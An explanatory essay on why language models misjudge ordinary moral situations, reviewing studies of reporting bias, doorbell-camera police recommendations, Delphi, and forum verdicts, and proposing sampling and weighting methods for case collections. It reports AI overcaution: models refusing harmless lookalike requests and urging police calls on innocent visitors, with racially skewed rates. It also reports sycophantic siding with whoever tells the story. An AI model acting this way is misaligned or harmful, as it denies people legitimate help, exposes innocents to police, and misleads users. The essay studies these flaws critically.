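Writers seldom mention breathing, because readers assume it, but they write at length about murders. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out in 2013 that someone who judged by word counts would think people murder more often than they breathe. Researchers call this reporting bias. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) tested whether three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, had the same bias.

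Shwartz and Choi used published American statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, then compared these figures with the scores that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave the same actions in sentences such as "The person is …". BERT rated "killed" the most likely action, just ahead of "married". They measured the distance from the real frequencies with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. It was 2.94 for raw word counts from text, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models did better than the word counts on some frequent actions, such as eating, but exaggerated rare events even more than the text did. When the largest GPT-2 continued a story about a man turning on a tap, two of its three continuations were about water and the third was "the man's blood was sprayed everywhere".

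Reporting bias may also explain why *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models distinguish possible events from impossible ones better than likely events from unlikely ones. Hardly anyone writes that a roast ate a guest, so a model learns that this doesn't happen. But people write about guests who slap their hosts, perhaps more often than about guests who thank them, so a model may misjudge which is more common.

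Larger models have overcome at least a simple form of reporting bias. Books mention green bananas more often than yellow ones, and RoBERTa ranked green as the usual colour of a banana. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of 521 objects. For the 198 objects that have one typical colour, word counts gave the right answer 44% of the time and RoBERTa 43%. After seeing five examples, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM were right 82% and 81% of the time. Larger versions of PaLM also gave answers closer to people's judgments and slightly further from the word counts.

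Those models are four years old, and current ones are far more capable, so today's chat models probably don't rate murder as more common than breathing. Colour is an easy test, though, because many texts imply that bananas are yellow. Very few indicate what share of late guests have a decent excuse, so a model could get the colour right and still be badly wrong about the guests.

### Calling the police about a visitor

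The clearest evidence that models wrongly identify trouble in uneventful situations comes from a study of doorbell camera videos. *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) used 928 short videos that owners of Amazon's Ring cameras shared on the Neighbors app. Paid annotators labelled what happened in the videos. In 39% of the videos, somebody stole something or tried to break into a home or car. In the rest, somebody waited at the door, left, or talked to the resident.

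Jain and colleagues showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten still frames from each video. They asked either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?", and repeated each question three times. The table gives the share of "yes" answers, excluding GPT-4's refusals. The last figures for Gemini and Claude are inferred from the paper's totals. GPT-4's last figure was 35% in neighbourhoods with a white majority and 42% in the others.

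| Model | Crime happening? | Call the police? (no crime in video) | Call the police? (crime in video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 11.9% | 35–42% |
| Gemini | 0% | 38.5% | about 58% |
| Claude | 12% | 43.0% | about 47% |

Claude recommended calling the police almost as often for harmless visits as for crimes. After allowing for other differences between the videos, it was about 26 percentage points less likely to recommend calling them for a car break-in than for someone waiting at the front door. Gemini treated a visitor who left immediately much like a thief. At night, all three models were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police.

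These answers don't fit the idea that the models expected crime everywhere. When asked directly whether a video showed a crime, they hardly ever said yes, even though more than a third of the videos did. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a person reading papers by a door was not committing a crime. Asked whether to call the police about the same video, it recommended calling because it is "better to be cautious". Overestimating how common burglary is should have affected both answers. The recommendations look more like excessive caution, which the models could have picked up when companies trained them to give safe advice. But such training might also make a model reluctant to accuse someone of a crime, so its answers about whether a video showed one may not reflect what it inferred from the frames.

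The wording of the prompt may have contributed too. Both questions began by telling the model that the video showed "an unfamiliar person near someone's home", which could make even a courier sound suspicious. Jain and colleagues think it unlikely that residents would call the police about 40% of harmless visits. They are probably right, but they didn't ask people the same questions, so the human figure is unknown.

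Even the harmless videos mostly showed visits that someone had found odd enough to share, because people post on Neighbors mainly about crime and safety. A random sample of doorbell footage would contain far more couriers and friends, and the models might recommend calling the police less often for those visits.

Suppose that 10,000 strangers come to the door and 10 of them commit a crime. If Gemini kept to the rates in the table, it would recommend calling the police about 6 of the criminals and about 3,850 of the others. Fewer than one in 600 of its recommendations would concern a real crime, compared with about half in the study's sample, where crimes were common.

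Some of the models' mistakes have nothing to do with the conduct in the videos. GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in neighbourhoods with more white residents, even after Jain and colleagues controlled for the activity, the time of day and the person's skin tone. The prompts didn't mention the neighbourhood, so the models must have responded to something in the frames. Together, the factors the researchers measured explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the answers.

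Companies have since replaced all three models. A later test, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), used risk questionnaires and found a similar split between belief and advice. The models expressed far more concern than people did about risks to health and morality. They also reported being very unwilling to take recreational risks, such as extreme sports, but often rated those risks as less worrying than people did. A chat model has no body to injure, so its answers about its own willingness to take risks may reflect how developers trained it to respond. The study also found that several models were less prone than people to most biases in decision-making, but not to a form of base-rate neglect, which means paying too little attention to how common something is.

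### A verdict on being adopted

Delphi was an early attempt to build a general moral judge. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on a large collection of people's judgments about short descriptions of behavior. Users could type in almost anything, and Delphi returned a brief moral judgment.

Delphi could take some account of circumstances. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, it judged "ignoring a phone call from my boss" to be bad, including during workdays, but accepted it "if I'm in a meeting". It also made mistakes in cases that most people would find easy. Jiang and colleagues reported that it struggled with unlawful acts, and gave the example that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

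Delphi also judged things that involve no wrongdoing. Nautilus reports that it answered "It's okay" to "being adopted", and that it rated becoming a robot as bad but becoming a cyborg as acceptable. "It's okay" may have been Delphi's closest answer to "there is nothing to judge here", but an adopted person would read it as permission from a machine.

It is harder to say whether Delphi's answer of "bad" for ignoring the boss's call was a mistake. Most people who miss such a call are driving, asleep or talking to somebody else, so a verdict on all missed calls should be lenient. But people who say they ignored a call usually mean that they saw it and chose not to answer. Delphi may have interpreted the words correctly, and it had no way to get more details about what had happened.

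By the time Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published a journal account of the project, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, millions of people were using chatbots to help them make decisions. A chatbot can avoid giving a verdict. In the doorbell study, Claude avoided a clear answer to the police question 44% of the time and Gemini 13%, even though the prompt told them to answer yes or no.

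Researchers often ask models for a verdict because verdicts are easier to count. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested how much the format matters by giving four chat models the same forum posts in different ways. One format required the models to choose one of the forum's five labels. Another gave them only the post, with no instructions, and a separate model sorted their free-form advice into the same five categories. Answers that gave no verdict came mostly from the format without instructions. Across three ways of asking, a model reached the same verdict every time for only 36% of posts. Even between the two formats that required a label, the verdicts matched only 68% of the time.

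Some of the disagreement came from sorting the free-form advice into the five categories. Two people who sorted a sample of it agreed on only 66% of the answers, but on 89% when they only had to decide whether the answer blamed the poster. The choice of posts probably also made the models look less consistent than a representative sample of the forum would have. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva included equal numbers of posts for four verdicts, as judged by GPT-4.1, so nobody was at fault in a quarter of the sample. The models' verdicts changed most on these posts, but only 7% of the comments that Botzer and his co-authors counted said that nobody was at fault.

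The instability matters most in ordinary situations, where usually nobody is to blame. If Ben asks a chat model whether he was wrong to arrive at 7:40, the answer may depend on whether his app prompts the model for a label.

### Details nobody has pointed out

A person who writes up a case does part of the judging by choosing which details to include. Someone posting about a dinner, for example, will mention the message they sent at ten past seven and leave out the weather and what was on the radio. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) calls this pre-highlighting. People who write test cases keep only the details that matter, describe them with words such as "steal" or "lie", and end with a question about what to do. A model that does well on such cases may do worse on an ordinary description, where nobody has picked out the important facts.

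To test this, they ran two experiments. The first used 12 cases from existing collections, including Chiu and her co-authors' *DailyDilemmas*. Six models and a group of lay people each listed the morally relevant features of a case, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a judgment and noted what else they would want to know. The researchers kept the best human answer for each case. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being told which came from a model.

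The second experiment used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories. GPT-4o rewrote the stories to remove morally loaded words and bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. Professional philosophers also answered these cases, and 586 new judges compared the answers.

Kilov and colleagues estimated a score β for each model, with the lay people's score set at zero. The probability that a judge would prefer the model's answer to the lay person's is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β)). The table gives this probability for judgments of who better identified the relevant features. "No clear difference" means the result could easily be due to chance.

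| Model | Cases from existing collections | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

Four of the six models beat lay people on the existing cases, but none did on the new ones, where three did worse. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting the features, but no model differed clearly from lay people at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a conclusion. The models may therefore reason as well as people once somebody has told them what to reason about.

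The researchers call this a striking reversal, but something other than the irrelevant detail could explain it. The models may have seen the existing cases during training, as Kilov and colleagues point out. The judges also changed. Most in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada, while 73% in the second lived in the United Kingdom. Because the scores only compare models with people, the models would also seem to get worse if the second group of lay people wrote better answers. A cleaner test would give the same judges two versions of each story, with and without the irrelevant detail.

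The judges may also have been unable to recognise good moral reasoning. They rated the philosophers no higher than the lay people on any question. On average, about 73% of judges agreed with the majority about which of two answers was better, but eight people tossing coins would average about 64%. Kilov and colleagues also accept that models and people write in different styles, which may have influenced the judges.

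*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) questions the use of human answers as a yardstick. It follows Haas and colleagues in separating moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for the right reasons). A model could copy the style of moral reasoning well enough to satisfy a judge without having any stable commitments. The paper therefore proposes testing competence by the structure of a model's judgments, without comparing them with people's.

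Kilov and colleagues' results still point to a risk that testing on recorded cases is likely to miss. Someone has already edited every case, so a model's accuracy on them can't show how well it would handle a week of someone's emails.

In the second experiment, Gemini was better than lay people at identifying what further information would help, though worse at spotting the relevant features. This is encouraging because in everyday life, asking a question can make up for missing a detail.

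### Refusing harmless requests

Companies train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model may also refuse harmless ones that look similar. A cook might ask which mushrooms are poisonous so that she can avoid them, or a nurse might ask what dose of a painkiller is fatal, in much the same words a poisoner would use.

In the doorbell study, GPT-4 refused to answer 28% of the time when Jain and colleagues asked whether a crime was happening, and 81% of the time when they asked whether to call the police. The videos were the same, so the difference came from the question. OpenAI may have had good reason to stop its model from deciding whether the police should visit a stranger, in which case many of the refusals were not mistakes. But GPT-4 answered the police question for some videos, and a user could have got more answers by asking again or changing the wording.

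It isn't clear whether GPT-4 refused more often when a video showed a crime. Jain and colleagues write that it did, but they also report that crimes appeared in only 21% of the videos it refused to judge and in 39% of all the videos, which implies the opposite. The refusals also make GPT-4's low rate of unnecessary police calls (11.9%) hard to compare with the other models' rates. Its rate covers only the 257 videos for which it answered the police question at least once, while theirs cover all 928.

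Tests for excessive refusal also have a selection problem. Researchers write harmless requests that closely resemble dangerous ones, because even a flawed model will answer a request for a soup recipe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model refuses 20% of these lookalikes and no other harmless requests, and that one harmless request in 1,000 is a lookalike. The test will show a refusal rate of 20%, but an ordinary user will get one unnecessary refusal in every 5,000 requests. A nurse will get many more, because lookalikes are a normal part of her work. A single refusal rate for harmless requests is therefore not very informative without a description of who is asking.

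The selection of training data could cause excessive refusal. If the examples of requests to refuse were all plainly dangerous and the examples of requests to answer were all plainly innocent, the model would have seen nothing near the line and might draw it in the wrong place. Court judgments have the opposite problem, with many close cases and few ordinary ones. Excessive refusal may also be deliberate, since a company that expects more criticism for one harmful answer than for many unhelpful ones will prefer a cautious model.

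### Siding with the person who asks

At least one widely used model rarely blamed forum posters, which is not what we would expect if reading about so many disputes made models eager to find fault. Sachdeva and van Nuenen asked three models to judge the 1,000 most disputed posts in their collection. Before the models debated each other, GPT-4.1 cleared the poster in 79% to 85% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in about 55%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 51%. Gemini blamed the poster alone in about a third of cases.

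Models also seem to side with whoever tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite a study in which Cheng and colleagues gave models opposing accounts of conflicts from the forum. In nearly half of cases, the models affirmed both sides. Such a model would tell Ben that he had done nothing wrong and tell Anna that she was right to be annoyed with him.

Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. A common explanation is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. But a model might also decide that the poster did nothing wrong for other reasons.

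The forum clears most posters, which is a reasonable default there because people who post tend to have a defence. A model that learned this default and applied it to everyone who describes a quarrel would clear far too many people. Its tendency to side with the user would then be a result of selection, even though it looks like the opposite of fault-finding.

Another error is that the model takes the account it reads at face value. Ben's account mentions the message he sent, and Anna's may not. Two fair-minded strangers who each heard only one account might well side with whichever person they heard. A model that affirms both accounts is inconsistent only if the accounts contain the same facts.

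The models' values may also matter. Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that GPT-4.1 appealed to personal autonomy and boundaries more often than the other two models, which put more weight on empathy and dialogue. A model that gives a lot of weight to autonomy will find no fault with most people who refused to do what a relative wanted, whether or not it is sycophantic.

Two results are evidence against the explanation that the models simply agree with the poster. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence in which the poster denied doing anything wrong, the models often became more likely to blame the poster. The models also blamed the poster more when the added sentence claimed that other people thought the poster had overreacted, or when the poster admitted to having behaved like this before. That would be expected if the models were taking the new information into account, although a model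 that simply agreed with the poster would also blame one who sounded guilty.

The models' verdicts depended strongly on how a story was told. Small changes, such as removing a sentence or altering the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the 4% to 13% that changed when models were asked the same thing again. Retelling the story without the forum's jargon, or in the third person, changed 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 altered posts and found the central conflict unchanged in all of them. A model's judgment of Ben could therefore depend on whether Ben or a friend describes the evening. The 24.3% doesn't measure how often models side with the user, because a verdict can change in either direction.

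The order of speaking also mattered. When two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3% of cases. When the models took turns, it tended to follow the verdicts already given. A single test of whether a model gives in to pressure could therefore make the same model look stubborn or compliant, depending on the order.

### Where people agree

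A model that had learned only from hard cases should do badly on easy ones. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, found the opposite pattern on r/AmItheAsshole. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, and compared the share of people who found the poster's conduct acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did:

Δ = |people's share − model's share|

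To make the comparison fair, the researchers put each post to a model as many times as people had judged it, an average of 32 times. Where more than 90% of commenters agreed, the models came close to people's verdicts. Where commenters split about evenly, Δ was about 0.34 for the GPT models and about 0.3 for a panel that combined answers from several companies' models.

Part of this pattern comes from the measure. Suppose a model always gives the same verdict on a post. Δ is 0.05 if 95% of people agree with that verdict and 0.45 if 55% do, although the model sides with the majority in both cases. A thoughtful person would also score badly on the disputed post, because she would give the same answer all 32 times. The result is a fair criticism of a model that is supposed to represent the range of human opinion, but it doesn't show that the model judges disputed cases worse than an individual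 would.

Russo and colleagues also report that in the most evenly split cases, even the best models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually that the conduct was acceptable. Because 63% of the original comments cleared the poster and 27% blamed them, "acceptable" is the best guess for anyone who can't tell from the details.

The posts behind these results were not typical of the forum. To avoid posts that the models might have memorised, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one without the forum's style. They then asked the same model three times whether the new version came from r/AmItheAsshole, and kept only the 1,618 posts (7.2%) that it never recognised. Posts about wedding guests and mothers-in-law may be easier to recognise than others, so the remaining posts may cover a different mix of conflicts. The researchers also dropped every comment that blamed everybody,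 blamed nobody or asked for more information. They say that the two labels they kept made up 98.6% of verdicts, but the shares they give for those labels add up to only 90%, and the shares in Botzer and his co-authors' count add up to 87%.

The good agreement on clear cases is some of the best evidence that models can handle easier conflicts. It is weaker evidence of how they handle ordinary situations, which people seldom post about.

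The models matched people less closely in their reasons than in their verdicts. The ten values that models mentioned most, including autonomy, care and respect, made up 82% of their mentions, while people's top ten made up 35% of theirs. Autonomy alone made up 22% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Models may draw on a narrower set of reasons, which might be enough for clear cases but not for disputed ones, or they may describe the same reasons in a more uniform vocabulary.

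### Changing one thing at a time

None of these studies trained the same model once on hard cases and once on ordinary ones, so they cannot directly show how the selection of training cases affects a model's judgment. Several changed one factor at a time, which gives indirect evidence about what causes the misjudgments.

The closest thing to a comparison of training data is an accidental one between two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. BERT learned partly from Wikipedia, which contains many biographies of dead people, and it overestimated how often people die. RoBERTa learned from the web and overestimated how often newsworthy events such as murders and arrests happen. Shwartz and Choi suggest that the training sources caused these errors, although the two models also differ in other ways.

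They also gave both models more than a million extra sentences from Wikipedia that mentioned the colour of something. The share of colours that BERT guessed correctly rose from 52% to 69%, so more exposure to the relevant facts can correct a model's impression. But the test sentences also came from Wikipedia, which mentions unusual cases such as blue cats, so the test measured how well the model matched Wikipedia's descriptions more than how well it matched the colours things usually have.

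Liu and colleagues came closer to keeping the data constant while changing the model. Versions of PaLM that differed mainly in size chose the right colour for 53%, 73% and 81% of the objects with one typical colour, from smallest to largest. All three versions learned from equally biased text, so biased text doesn't produce a fixed amount of error. If moral judgment works the same way, larger models may already infer a good deal about ordinary conduct that nobody wrote down. This is uncertain, because a model can check what it has learned about bananas against many kinds of text but may have no similar check on how often people are to blame.

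Other changes needed no training. Russo and colleagues sampled sets of values that people often mention when discussing a topic, such as money or family, and told a model to use one set for each answer. They report that this improved the match with people's judgments by 64%. The model could evidently produce a wider range of judgments than it gave by default, so its training data were not the only limit. But the sets of values came from comments on the forum, and a model that matches the forum more closely also moves closer to the forum's selection of people and quarrels.

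## How to build case collections that include ordinary situations

Some AI researchers now build case repositories, which are sets of cases with judgments that an AI system can consult when it handles a new case. Unlike courts and forums, which collect cases for their own purposes, these researchers can include situations that nobody argued about, but so far they have mostly started with hard questions.

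### How existing projects choose cases

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a method for building case collections and try it on legal questions that people might ask a chatbot. They began with 33 "seed" questions, many from the Reddit community r/legaladvice, and looked for ones where several values could affect the right response. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. Twenty legal experts discussed which of five kinds of response, including a refusal, a specific answer and a follow-up question, would suit each question. They named the facts that would affect their choice, such as whether children play the games. GPT-4 then rewrote the questions with those facts changed. In one version of the game company's question the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect it separately,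 and in a third they share it with the company. In the method's final step, members of the public rate the responses and correct any rewritten questions that make no sense.

An undisputed case could get into Feng and colleagues' repository only by accident, because someone looking for conflicting values would not choose a customer returning a shirt with the receipt. GPT-4 might produce an easy question by changing the company in a seed question to one that collects no data, but every version stays close to a hard seed. Feng and colleagues also suspect that a case makes a weak precedent if people don't care much about the outcome, which would count against many ordinary questions. They plan to add new questions that have no close precedent in the repository, and the shirt return could be added this way. But storing one example of each kind of question would still not show how common each kind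 is.

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026, first written in 2024), Caputo objects that the experts decide in advance which facts can matter. He proposes that the public choose principles such as fairness, a language model write edge cases for each, and people judge whether the principle applies. This would bring in more points of view, but the examples would be hard by design. When people who started from different principles give the same answer, he would also keep that agreement for the model to use. Easy, undisputed situations would pass this test if someone included them.

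Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past decisions are a better guide than written rules. In one task, people or a model decided whether to keep or remove a Reddit comment. The system found the 15 most similar past comments, the decision-maker marked the relevant ones, and the moderators' decisions on those determined the answer. In the other task, they rated how toxic social media posts were. Across the two tasks, past decisions beat rules in four of five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for GPT-4 Turbo.

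The exception was comment moderation on r/AmItheAsshole, where people gained 3.3 points and the model gained 10.6, though either gain could be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less there because its moderators tolerate ambiguous comments. But people judged only about 30 comments from that community and 10 from r/Coronavirus, so the difference between the communities may not be real.

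Chen and Zhang's collection includes easy comments, such as a plain advertisement for a chat group. However, they left out communities whose moderators nearly always made the same decision. This was reasonable, since a system that always answered "keep" would look excellent in such a community, but it also excluded the places where most comments are unremarkable.

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to handle dangerous requests using short rules with example cases instead of long lists of rules. These models gave more helpful answers to harmless requests than models trained on the long lists. But for their final method, they assume a set of requests that a model should refuse, and mention only that safe ones could be added. The only undisputed cases that can get in are therefore the clearly dangerous ones. They also penalise the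 model for drifting far from its earlier version, whose habits partly make up for the missing ordinary requests.

*PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a field study in which students in two university classes used concrete cases to write their own rules on AI in coursework. A class could include a use that nobody minds, such as checking spelling, but people have little reason to propose a case for discussion if they expect everyone to agree.

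The contents of a case store can change a model's decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports tests of three models on invented refund, warranty and claim requests, chosen because they were close calls for one of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models' decisions shifted towards the recorded outcomes of similar past cases. For DeepSeek, the shift was tens of percentage points when the past cases were close variants of the request, and much smaller when they were variants of a different one. In the two models tested for both effects, the facts of the past cases shifted decisions the other way. A store with many wrongly refused claims could therefore lead a model to refuse valid ones. Past cases may matter less when the rules give a clear answer.

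A search for similar cases also returns the nearest ones even if none is close. If a store contains only disputes, a search about an ordinary dinner will return fifteen disputes. Chen and Zhang let the decision-maker mark a case as irrelevant, which helps, but a decision-maker who rejects all fifteen has no precedent.

### Sampling from diaries and logs

Builders who want ordinary cases need a source that records situations whether or not anyone complained. The best source depends on what the AI system will do. A chatbot mostly handles what people ask it, so a log of real requests is a good match. A doorbell camera that assesses every visitor, or an assistant that reads all of someone's email, encounters many situations that nobody has asked about, so a diary is closer to what those systems see.

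The phone diary study by Hofmann and his co-authors showed how often people notice something moral or immoral, but it was not designed to describe the rest of their day. To collect ordinary cases, researchers could signal people at random times and ask them to describe the last thing they did that affected somebody else. They would ask whether anyone had behaved badly only afterwards, because people asked this first would look for a story worth telling.

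Logs are much larger than diaries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a representative sample of conversations and found that nearly 80% were about practical guidance, seeking information or writing. According to a United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, users ask for advice or information in 49% of messages, ask the model to do something in 40%, and express something in 11%. Only 1.9% of messages are about relationships and personal reflection, so a researcher would have to search about 53,000 messages to find 1,000 of them.

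Looking only at that 1.9% would miss many everyday moral decisions. Ben is more likely to ask a chatbot to write his apology to Anna than to ask whether he owes her one. In the data, his request would count as writing, but the chatbot still has to decide how much blame the apology should accept.

The mix of requests also depends on which log is used. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, analysed 37,845 conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose users got free access to a chatbot in return for their transcripts. Practical guidance made up 14.7% of these conversations, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's worldwide data, and most of the conversations were about work. Australians may use chatbots differently from other people, but the way WildChat recruited its users probably contributed to the difference. In a separate paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*,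 Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) point out that the users of such collections chose an unusual website, which skews the data towards technical people.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories. The resulting 202,590 conversations, from December 2022 to February 2026, include ordinary ones. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country. The share in which people expressed themselves grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more.

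These donors are selected too. They do small paid jobs online, two thirds are men, and all were willing to share their histories. Some also talk to ChatGPT far more than others. A quarter had 15 conversations or fewer, and another quarter had 193 or more. If a researcher draws conversations at random, someone with 193 is about thirteen times as likely to appear as someone with 15. Random draws of conversations are right for testing how a chatbot handles its daily traffic, but to learn what kinds of question people have, the researcher should draw people first, then one or more conversations from each, and record the chance of selection at both steps.

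OpenAI's figures also have gaps. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers only consumer plans, so it understates use at work and in education. OpenAI publishes topics by age only for users who gave their age. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, so data on its users leave out most people.

Even a perfect chatbot log would contain only situations that somebody asked about. Asking a chatbot is private and takes less effort than posting on a forum, so logs should contain more small worries than forums do. But a guest who tells the host they will be late, arrives late and has a pleasant evening has no question to ask. Researchers could find out how many situations the log misses by asking diary-study participants whether they had consulted a chatbot about each event.

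### Pairing hard cases with easy ones

A collection of hard cases is still useful if its builders add similar easy ones. This resembles casuistry, which Feng and colleagues describe as reasoning from the circumstances of particular cases instead of strictly applying a theory. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who defended the method in the 1980s, emphasised its use of paradigm cases, in which the right answer is obvious. The casuist starts from one of these and works towards harder cases, asking at each step whether the differences matter.

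Suppose the hard case is Ben's, in which Anna heard nothing for ten minutes. The builders vary only the length of the wait. They ask ten people about a guest who left the host without word for five minutes, then about one who sent word on time, shortening the wait until at least nine agree that the guest did nothing wrong. Then they lengthen it to fifteen minutes, then twenty, until at least nine agree that he was inconsiderate. The collection keeps Ben's case and the easy case on each side. A model can use the collection to estimate how far Ben is from a plainly decent guest and from a plainly rude one. GPT-4's variations in *Case Repositories* could serve the same purpose if the builders kept generating them until people agreed.

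Critics of casuistry worried that people could use it manipulatively, for example by moving in small steps from an innocent case until they had excused almost anything. Including both clearly acceptable and clearly wrong cases in a collection makes this harder, because each new case also has to be compared with the clearly wrong ones.

The builders still have to decide which fact to change. Caputo borrows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that any two cases are alike and unlike in infinitely many ways. Easy cases that actually occurred may differ from Ben's in several ways at once, as when a guest passes on a message through someone else. If the builders have a log, they should therefore also search it for similar cases that everyone judges the same way. They should label invented variations as invented and leave them out of any estimate of how common something is, because the variations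 weren't sampled from a population.

### A plan for 1,000 labels

Suppose researchers have a log of the 10,000 late guests from the earlier example. It shows how long each host waited without word, but not who was in the wrong, and the researchers can afford to have people label 1,000 cases. They label all 500 close cases, in which the host waited up to twenty minutes, and a random 500 of the other 9,500. Importance weighting then counts each close case once and each of the other labeled cases 19 times, because those had a 1 in 19 chance of selection.

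| Group | Guests | Labelled | Weight | Labelled guests in the wrong | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close cases | 500 | 500 | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 500 | 19 | about 26 | about 500 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | | about 276 | about 750 |

Without weights, the estimate from the labels is that about 28% of late guests are in the wrong. With weights, the estimate averages 7.5%, which is correct. Any single weighted estimate will typically be off by about 0.9 percentage points, because it depends on how many rude guests are among the 500 chosen at random.

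A simple random sample of 1,000 guests would estimate the base rate slightly more accurately, with a typical error of 0.8 points, but it would contain only about 50 close cases. The plan's 500 close cases reduce the typical error in locating the ten-minute point, where the verdict changes, from about 70 seconds to about 22.

The researchers have to sort the guests into groups before anyone judges their cases. Real logs rarely record the length of a wait, so a program might have to guess which cases are close. Any close cases it misses go into the group with the other guests, where each still has a known chance of selection. The estimate becomes noisier but is still right on average. If the researchers discard every case the program labels easy, they can't correct its mistakes later.

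For each case, the builders should record which pool it came from, which group it was in, and its chance of selection. They should also keep cases that the judges labelled "nothing to judge" or "need to know more", because dropping them would filter the collection again after it had been carefully sampled.

### Testing on the everyday mix

The same 1,000 labels can be used to test a model. Among the labelled guests, the ten-minute rule from the earlier example makes 125 mistakes. The suspicious rule, which also blames one in ten of the guests who sent word, makes about 172, so it looks only somewhat worse. After weighting, however, their error rates are 1.25% and about 10%. This difference could easily have failed to show up in the 119 recorded cases, which included only nine guests who sent word. The labelled sample includes about 474, so the difference is practically impossible to miss.

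Researchers should report accuracy on the close cases as well as the weighted accuracy. A model that blames nobody would misjudge only 7.5% of late guests, but it would misjudge half of the close cases and all of the clearly rude guests.

If a model can look up the labelled cases, the researchers need to keep some out of its store so that it can't look up the answers to test questions. They could put half of each group in the store and test on the other half, doubling the weights to 2 and 38. They should also store the weights, so that a model asked about late guests in general doesn't take 28% as the base rate.

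### Whether easy cases are worth labelling

If the aim is to find out where the verdict changes, most of the labels should go to close cases, because easy cases teach a model very little about that. But easy cases can reveal problems that nobody expected, and researchers can't learn from close cases how common those problems are among the other guests. If they label 500 of the other guests and find no such problems, they can be 95% confident that the problems affect less than about 0.6% of that group, or fewer than 60 of the 9,500 guests.

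Easy cases also take less work to label. Suppose, for illustration, that a close case needs ten judges to measure how far people disagree, while an ordinary one needs two to confirm that they agree. In a collection with 500 of each, the close cases would take 5,000 judgments and the ordinary ones 1,000, so the ordinary half would take only a sixth of the total labeling effort.

Jin and colleagues' results support using more of the ordinary cases for testing than for training. They report that their final method reduced unnecessary refusals, even though they trained on requests that a model should refuse. A model that already handles ordinary requests well may need few new examples of them, but its developers would still need ordinary requests to test whether training made it worse. Jin and colleagues' test of harmless requests only partly checks this, because it uses requests that sound harmful,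 such as a question about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company.

### Private conversations

Logs contain things people would never post publicly. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked their participants for consent and gave them a script that removed names and contact details before the files left their computers. But a story can identify someone without naming them, and a participant's consent doesn't cover what they say about other people. People with embarrassing histories may also refuse to take part, which would leave out some of the cases that matter most.

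Chatterji and colleagues protected users by classifying their conversations automatically. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that, as a result, outside researchers get only summary statistics and can't reanalyse the data.

Summary statistics may be enough for weighting a public collection, since researchers need to know how common each kind of situation is, not what any particular person wrote. A company could count the kinds in its own log and publish only the totals. The kinds would have to be much narrower than OpenAI's current 24 topics. As Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note, "practical guidance" covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. It also doesn't separate a guest who sent word from one who didn't. Counts can't help with kinds of situations that are missing from the public collection.

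A company could also have its own staff label the log and publish rewritten versions of the cases. This would protect users better, but the rewriting might highlight the relevant facts in advance, which is the problem Kilov and colleagues found in existing test cases.

### Rare and serious cases

A random sample can miss rare situations that are too serious to leave out. Suppose that among the 9,500 other guests there are five whose accounts suggest that they are in danger, such as one who is late because his partner had locked him in the house. The random sample of 500 would include none of the five about 76% of the time. The researchers should search the log for signs of danger and label every case they find, giving each a weight of 1. This would require few labels, and it follows the same logic as King and Zeng's advice to keep every war and sample the peaceful pairs of countries.

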